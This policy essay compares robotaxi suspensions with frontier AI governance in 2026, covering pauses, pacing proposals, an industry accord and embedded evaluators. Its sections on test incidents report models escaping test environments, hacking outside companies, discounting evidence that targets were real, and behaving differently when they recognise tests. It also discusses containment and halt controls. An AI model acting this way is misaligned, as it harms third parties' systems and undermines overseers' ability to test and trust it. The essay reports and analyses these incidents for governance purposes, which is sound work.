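Two events led California to act. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes three cars entering a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. On November 6, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. The first date is uncertain because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the Burlingame incident in the previous week, which fits November 9 better. There may have been two incidents with three cars each, or one that the sources date differently.

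The DMV acted within six days, barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California on November 11 and calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It gave weight to the failure of the corrective measures that followed the May incidents. Waymo could still serve surface streets, and it continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

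The order became public on November 17. By then Waymo had also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Waymo cited safety, which is plausible because the same software drove its cars in those cities.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns cars responding badly to hand signals from police, and followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer directing it. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on November 6. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. It still had no final remedy on November 30, and the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

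*Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, reports that freeway rides were still suspended in early December, with no date for their return. It describes Tesla and Zoox as catching up.

California stopped this service before the closed-lane incidents had caused any reported injuries or collisions. Waymo's committee had acted faster, ordering its May restriction within a day. The DMV's main contribution was to take away Waymo's power to decide when to restart. A company that is losing fares every day may judge its fix too generously, even if it was honest and quick when it first stopped.

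No public document shows that competition affected Waymo's decision to resume freeway service in the summer. Waymo was planning to expand its fleet fivefold at the time, which would have given it a reason to want the service back even without rivals.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's own public account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. On August 18, OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

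OpenAI made several changes before or after it resumed. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and it has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Cutting off a model's internet access resembles taking Waymo's cars off freeways. In each case, the company kept the system running but kept it out of the setting where it had failed. A developer can therefore limit a model to an operational design domain during training, even though the model has none once it is on sale. The drawback is that a model that will work on the internet eventually has to be tested there.

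The comparison with Waymo is less favorable on restarting. OpenAI decided for itself that its changes were good enough to restart, as Waymo had in June. Waymo was wrong, and people found out because its cars drove past cones and police on a public freeway. If OpenAI's new containment fails, the first evidence will probably be in its own logs.

### Tests that reached real systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

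Anthropic blamed the models as well as the error. It judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

In a separate incident in July, Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The institute says no harm resulted.

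*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Better labels on tests are therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent such attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

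Meta confirmed a similar failure, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Failures at three developers within a few months suggest a weakness in how the industry runs these tests, more than carelessness at one company.

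These developers may not have had a legal duty to tell the public. The incidents don't clearly meet the tests for a critical safety incident in California's frontier AI act, since none is known to have killed or injured anyone and Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases. From what is known, the OpenAI incident may not have qualified either. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing the incidents, but a less candid developer could probably have kept quiet without breaking that law.

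An outside authority would also have had trouble ordering a halt. California's act gives officials no power to suspend training, and the European Commission's power over models on the market is poorly suited to stopping a training run or a private test elsewhere. The UK institute could stop its own test but not anyone else's. The US government might have improvised, as it did with export controls in June, but no American agency had explicit power to stop a frontier training run the way California's DMV could bar Waymo from freeways.

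### The cases side by side

The table lists Waymo's spring and autumn failures separately because different people ordered the stop.

| Case | What happened | Who made it known | Who could order a stop, and who did | Time to the stop | Who paid | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Test car killed a pedestrian | Police and the NTSB | Uber or Arizona; Uber acted first | 1 day | The victim; Uber, by settlement; the employee, by conviction | Some paused; Waymo kept driving |
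| Cruise, 2023 | Robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian | Cruise in part; the DMV disclosed the dragging | Cruise or California; California acted first | 22 days | The pedestrian; Cruise and GM | Waymo expanded |
| Waymo, spring 2026 | 13 entries into closed freeway lanes | Waymo, in its recall filing | Waymo or California; Waymo acted | 1 day after the May incidents | Waymo, in lost service | Tesla and Zoox kept operating |
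| Waymo, autumn 2026 | 11 more entries; a car tried to pass a police roadblock | Waymo, the DMV and a widely shared video | Waymo or California; California acted first | 2 to 6 days after the Burlingame incident | Waymo; riders, in longer trips | Tesla and Zoox gained ground |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI | OpenAI; no agency had a clear power | Not clear | OpenAI, in lost research time | No matching pause known |
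| Testing incidents, 2026 | Models entered or acted against real outside systems | The developers and a UK government institute | Whoever ran the test | Not clear | Owners of the affected systems, in part | Several had the same problem |

The table can't show how often failures lead to a stop. These cases are well known because somebody stopped the system or disclosed what it had done, and any failures that stayed hidden are missing from the table. This gap is a bigger problem for the AI cases, since most of what the public knows about them comes from the organizations that ran the models.

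Six rows are also too few to show that government powers make an industry safer. Uber's fatal crash happened in a state with weak oversight, and Waymo's closed-lane incidents, which injured nobody, happened in one with strong oversight. But the two companies also had different software, and the events were eight years apart. Testing the effect of oversight would require many similar companies under different rules. The table can't show the effect of competition either, because every company in it had rivals. A single case can still show that something is possible. The Cruise case shows that a regulator can remain unaware of a serious fact for days while more than 100 employees know it.

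### Parking a fleet and recalling a model

Waymo owns every car that runs its software, so it told NHTSA that it had no owners or dealers to notify. It updated all 3,871 cars in 13 days, and took them off freeways in less time than that.

Stopping a car can itself be dangerous. Cruise's robotaxi caused some of the woman's injuries while trying to reach a safer place to stop, and a fleet that stops in the middle of the road can block ambulances, so engineers have to design the stop as carefully as the driving. Ending a training run carries fewer physical dangers, and OpenAI's 35 seconds compares well with the fastest a fleet could stop.

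A hosted model that customers already use is between the two. The developer can switch it off within minutes, but other organizations depend on it. The developer therefore needs a fallback, such as an older model kept ready to take over, much as a robotaxi needs a safe place to pull over. A developer that has deleted or stopped maintaining the older model will find a shutdown more disruptive and be more reluctant to order one.

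An open-weight model has no such switch. After discovering a dangerous fault, the developer can publish a corrected version, warn users and ask websites to remove the old files, but people who want the fault can keep their copies. Releasing an open-weight model is therefore final, as Tan's model assumes all deployment is, and the developer has to find and fix dangerous faults beforehand instead of relying on a recall, as a carmaker can.

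None of the cases here was about an open-weight model, so this conclusion comes from how the technology works and not from experience of a failed recall. The concern is with models capable enough that one user could do great harm, not with every open-weight model. A small model that writes bad poetry, for example, doesn't need to be recalled. The developer has to judge whether a model is capable of great harm before knowing all its faults.

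Shutting a model down completely doesn't undo what it has already done. If the model has entered another company's systems, that company still has to find out what changed. Damage from a robotaxi also remains after the car is parked, but it is usually in one place where investigators can see it.

### What a halted company loses

Waymo lost freeway rides in five of its 15 metropolitan areas but continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. Some riders will have switched to Uber or Tesla for longer trips, but Waymo can win them back. A loss this local and partial should make a robotaxi company willing to stop.

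One state's suspension of Cruise led to a nationwide halt within two days, because the same software and management were under suspicion everywhere. GM then had to decide whether to pay for a long recovery while Waymo expanded. Even a suspension limited to one state can damage a company's reputation in the others and strain its investors' patience. A robotaxi company facing a serious failure may therefore fear a stop nearly as much as an AI developer does.

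The developer fears losing its lead everywhere at once. Whether that fear is justified depends on how long the pause lasts. Under the formula in Gan's model, falling 11 days behind would worsen a developer's odds against one rival by less than 3%, while falling nine months behind, the length of Uber's absence from public roads, would roughly halve them. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a short pause harms a developer's odds only slightly, even in a race with a large prize.

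OpenAI's experience is consistent with that. It paused some of its work in August and more in September, and two months later it still offered one of the strongest public models. It could also keep earning revenue from its existing models while training was stopped. A pause that delayed a release by months would test the fear properly, but no leading developer is known to have tried one.

Companies fear an open-ended stop much more than an 11-day one, because they can't tell in advance how much it will cost. Waymo now faces an open-ended stop, and the DMV will decide when it may return. That power helps the DMV make sure a fix works, but it also gives companies a stronger reason to hide failures.

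Regulators found out within weeks that Cruise had given them an incomplete account, because the crash happened on a city street, a person was injured, and another agency knew the facts. A failed test or a contained leak at an AI developer has fewer witnesses. A government that gained the power to halt training, but had no independent way to see what happens inside the companies, might hear about fewer incidents like the ones in 2026.

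## What the companies ask of governments and of each other

Robotaxi companies mostly ask lawmakers to let them grow faster under one set of national rules. Leading AI developers want national rules too, but since the summer of 2026 several have also asked for limits on how fast they and their rivals may advance. No robotaxi company is known to have asked for such limits.

### What robotaxi companies seek

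In the United States, the federal government regulates how cars are built, and the states regulate who may drive them. A driverless car falls under both. The companies want Congress to preempt, or override, state rules on the design and performance of driverless cars. In February 2026, executives from Waymo and Tesla asked a Senate committee for a national framework.

The main House bill at the time, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, had the same name as one of the bills that failed in 2017. The 2026 bill would override such state rules and let each manufacturer exempt up to 90,000 cars a year from federal vehicle standards, up from 2,500. The higher cap matters most to companies like Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel. In return, companies would have to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

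A House subcommittee approved the bill that month, but the limit of 2,500 still applied to Zoox in the summer. Frazier and Thierer wrote in their 2026 R Street Institute article that Congress still had not passed a national framework and that the new House effort faced the same opponents as in 2017.

The companies have had more success in loosening reporting duties. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to scrap the federal crash-reporting order, which Tesla disliked. The regulator kept the order but relaxed it in June 2025. Results in the states are mixed. Nevada granted the fleet sizes that companies requested. In January 2026, New York's governor proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan a month later.

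There is no public record of robotaxi rivals agreeing to slow down. Toyota and Nvidia paused road tests after Uber's fatal crash, but did so separately. Some companies have written joint best practices through an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, but rivals don't voluntarily pool their mileage and crash records. A robotaxi company has little need for a joint slowdown because it can avoid most of its own crashes by slowing down alone.

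### The call to pace frontier AI

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it (Nolan, 2026). A few days later it had 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

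Frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their reason, as reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is the shared-hazard problem in racing models, where one developer's restraint protects nobody from the others.

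The timing probably helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterward that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had just urged developers to do this together, arguing in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) that it was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. State lawmakers have never asked robotaxi companies to coordinate with their rivals.

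Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation on November 30. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, summarizes its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
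- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Developers would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- A model that passed a capability threshold could not be trained further or deployed without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the model from the start.

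The wait delays research by less than its full length because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days sets the research back by W(1 − 1/s) days. With s at 1.4, a 14-day wait sets it back four days and a 90-day wait 26 days. With s at 3, the delays are about nine and 60 days. The rule therefore slows research more when each new model would speed it up more, which is when the danger of runaway self-improvement is greatest.

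Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Falling six weeks behind would worsen a developer's odds against one rival by about 10%, according to the illustrative formula in Gan's model. A wait required by law of every American developer would not set any of them back relative to the others.

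### What to limit, and how to measure it

A regulator can limit a robotaxi company by capping the number of cars it operates, but limiting AI capabilities requires a measure of capability, and developers disagree about which to use.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on November 30 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

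Pachocki suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model assigns each token in a sample a probability, p, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, so a better predictor has a lower score. If the model gives every token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Developers have used this measure for years and can calculate it with little computation.

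Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with his company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at its perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models in the ways that matter most for self-improvement.

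Perplexity also has no natural human reference point. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next token, which is the skill perplexity measures. A limit on how far AI may exceed people would need some other measure to link a model's perplexity to what it can do. Tests of specific dangerous abilities would be harder to agree on and keep current, but they would come closer to measuring the hazard.

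### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan's paper discusses, is a voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, refers to it as one of its signatories. (Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

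*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, and a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

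The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the weak point was how executives handled the warnings. The board committee in the fourth layer is meant to catch this, but it can do so only if the warnings reach it.

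Gan models the race and finds that the accord does not slow it, since the accord sets no limit on speed and each developer gains as much as before from hurrying. The accord's audits could still make development at a given speed less dangerous. They would also help developers trust one another's restraint if rivals could see the results, but the companies made no commitment on speed for an auditor to verify.

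### Anthropic's leaked bill

While Amodei was calling for stronger rules, Anthropic was circulating a milder bill in Congress. Politico published it on October 16, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill differs from Amodei's November outline on three important points.

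| Issue | Anthropic's bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators need no license | The government or licensed testers |
| Blocking a model | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Testing comes with the power to block releases and internal training |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

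Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The November outline may reflect what Amodei wanted all along, or it may be a response to the criticism. The next draft of the bill will be better evidence of Anthropic's position, because an essay commits the company to very little.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group founded in 2025 that wants one national AI policy and campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Some AI leaders have therefore asked, as robotaxi companies have, for national rules that preempt state ones.

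David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics who want more regulation have a similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace while his company is winning.

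Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a pact among AI companies to build models more slowly could look like such an agreement. The companies have asked for an exemption, a request that *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls a ruse. A limit set by law would avoid the problem because the companies wouldn't have to agree with each other.

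### Competition with China

Both industries cite China but draw different conclusions. Waymo and Tesla told the Senate that America could lose its lead in driverless cars without national rules. Frazier and Thierer make the same case, pointing out that China treats automated cars as a "strategic industry" and combines national policy with local experiments. They also predict, without giving evidence, that more than 20% of cars sold in China will be driverless by 2030.

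Chinese companies pose a limited threat to Waymo at home, because a federal rule bars Chinese software for automated driving from new cars sold in the United States starting with the 2027 model year. They compete with Waymo mainly in cities such as London. If Pony.ai wins riders there, Waymo loses some business, but its cars in Phoenix don't become more dangerous. Competition with China is a reasonable argument for consistent rules, but it is little help in deciding how strict they should be.

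In AI, the argument usually supports racing. If China will build a dangerous system anyway, American restraint only changes who builds it first. Players in Tan's model rush to deploy because they make the same assumption. Amodei accepts part of this argument, since he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat because it is ahead, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve its lead. According to Parekh, Amodei puts that lead over China at six to twelve months at most.

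A lead of that size allows modest limits. At the earlier assumption of s = 1.4, a 90-day wait sets developers back about 26 days per generation of models, though several generations would use up most of a six-month lead if China didn't slow down too. Export controls may not preserve the lead if Chinese developers can learn from American models by distillation. Amodei therefore also wants an agreement with China on safety. So far the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't limit the speed of development.

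In June, Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). By November, Amodei had ruled out a pause but still supported a slowdown.

### Safety cases on the road and in the lab

A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a car poses no unreasonable risk in a given city. It then breaks this into smaller claims about, for example, the brakes, the software's behavior and the remote staff, and gives evidence for each. Waymo published its approach in 2023. An industry standard called UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, lists what a safety case for an automated car should cover.

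OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. The method is similar to the one used for robotaxis, but the evidence is much harder to obtain, because a general-purpose model has no operational design domain to narrow the claim and no record like Waymo's crash data to support it.

To make a safety case, an AI developer can argue that its model is incapable of a given harm, that outside controls would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to attempt it. The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve. The second is strongest during training and internal use, when the developer decides what the model can access, so safety cases may work better inside the company than after release.

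In one version of the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though both numbers are judgments. The scenario relies on someone other than the developer to decide whether a safety case is good enough. OpenAI's own staff could approve a weak one because a release was urgent.

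Waymo's experience shows that a safety case is only as good as its list of what could go wrong. The company had a developed safety case process and a serious safety organization, yet its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a fix it considered adequate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR the same kind of access as an employee. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

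Robotaxi companies have no outside evaluators working inside them because regulators get much of their evidence from the road. At an AI company, such an evaluator may be the only outsider who could notice that staff had broken a 14-day wait by using a new model for capabilities research on the third day. Pacing would be very hard to verify without these evaluators.

But the evaluators depend on the companies they examine. These arrangements are voluntary, so an AI company can send its evaluator away, as a bank can't do with its examiner. None of them gives an evaluator the power to stop anything, whereas California's DMV could bar Waymo from freeways over the company's objections. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators and blocking powers into law would bring AI oversight closer to the DMV's kind of authority. Even then, it would matter who chose the evaluators, because an evaluator who hopes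 a company will invite them back has a reason to be lenient.

### Shared hazard or an advantage for incumbents

The AI leaders may be making these requests because they fear a catastrophe that no company can prevent alone, or because they expect the rules to protect their position. Either motive would lead them to ask for joint limits, since firms that slow down together can all gain, whether by avoiding a shared accident or just by saving money on computers.

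Waymo has a clear lead over its American rivals and would benefit from a rule that froze every company's fleet at its current size, but it isn't known to have asked for one. This suggests that wanting to protect a lead isn't enough to produce calls for a slowdown. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because AI developers also face bills that would impose harsher rules, and a company that expects regulation has reason to propose a version it can accept.

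Anthropic has also made some commercial sacrifices before any law requires it to. Besides the delay, it is moving more than 100 staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until its defenses against misuse improve. Anthropic can end these experiments when it likes. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the costs to be ruinous, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

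Amodei argues that a leading company can pull rivals toward better safety practices, but concedes that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence while asking others to be careful, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that setting an example from second place would work to some extent, though less powerfully.

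The terms of the proposals are more revealing than the motives behind them. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had followed the new rules, and a company seeking protection would be unlikely to propose that. Rules that apply only near the frontier also spare small companies, although they would start to apply to a newcomer just as it became a serious rival. The preemption in Anthropic's October bill and its high bar for blocking a model look much more like ordinary lobbying.

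AI leaders probably ask for a limit on the pace of development because they fear a shared hazard, but commercial interest explains some of the conditions they attach. Congress could adopt the limit without those conditions, for example by imposing a waiting period on every developer while refusing to override state laws or to let companies choose their own evaluators.
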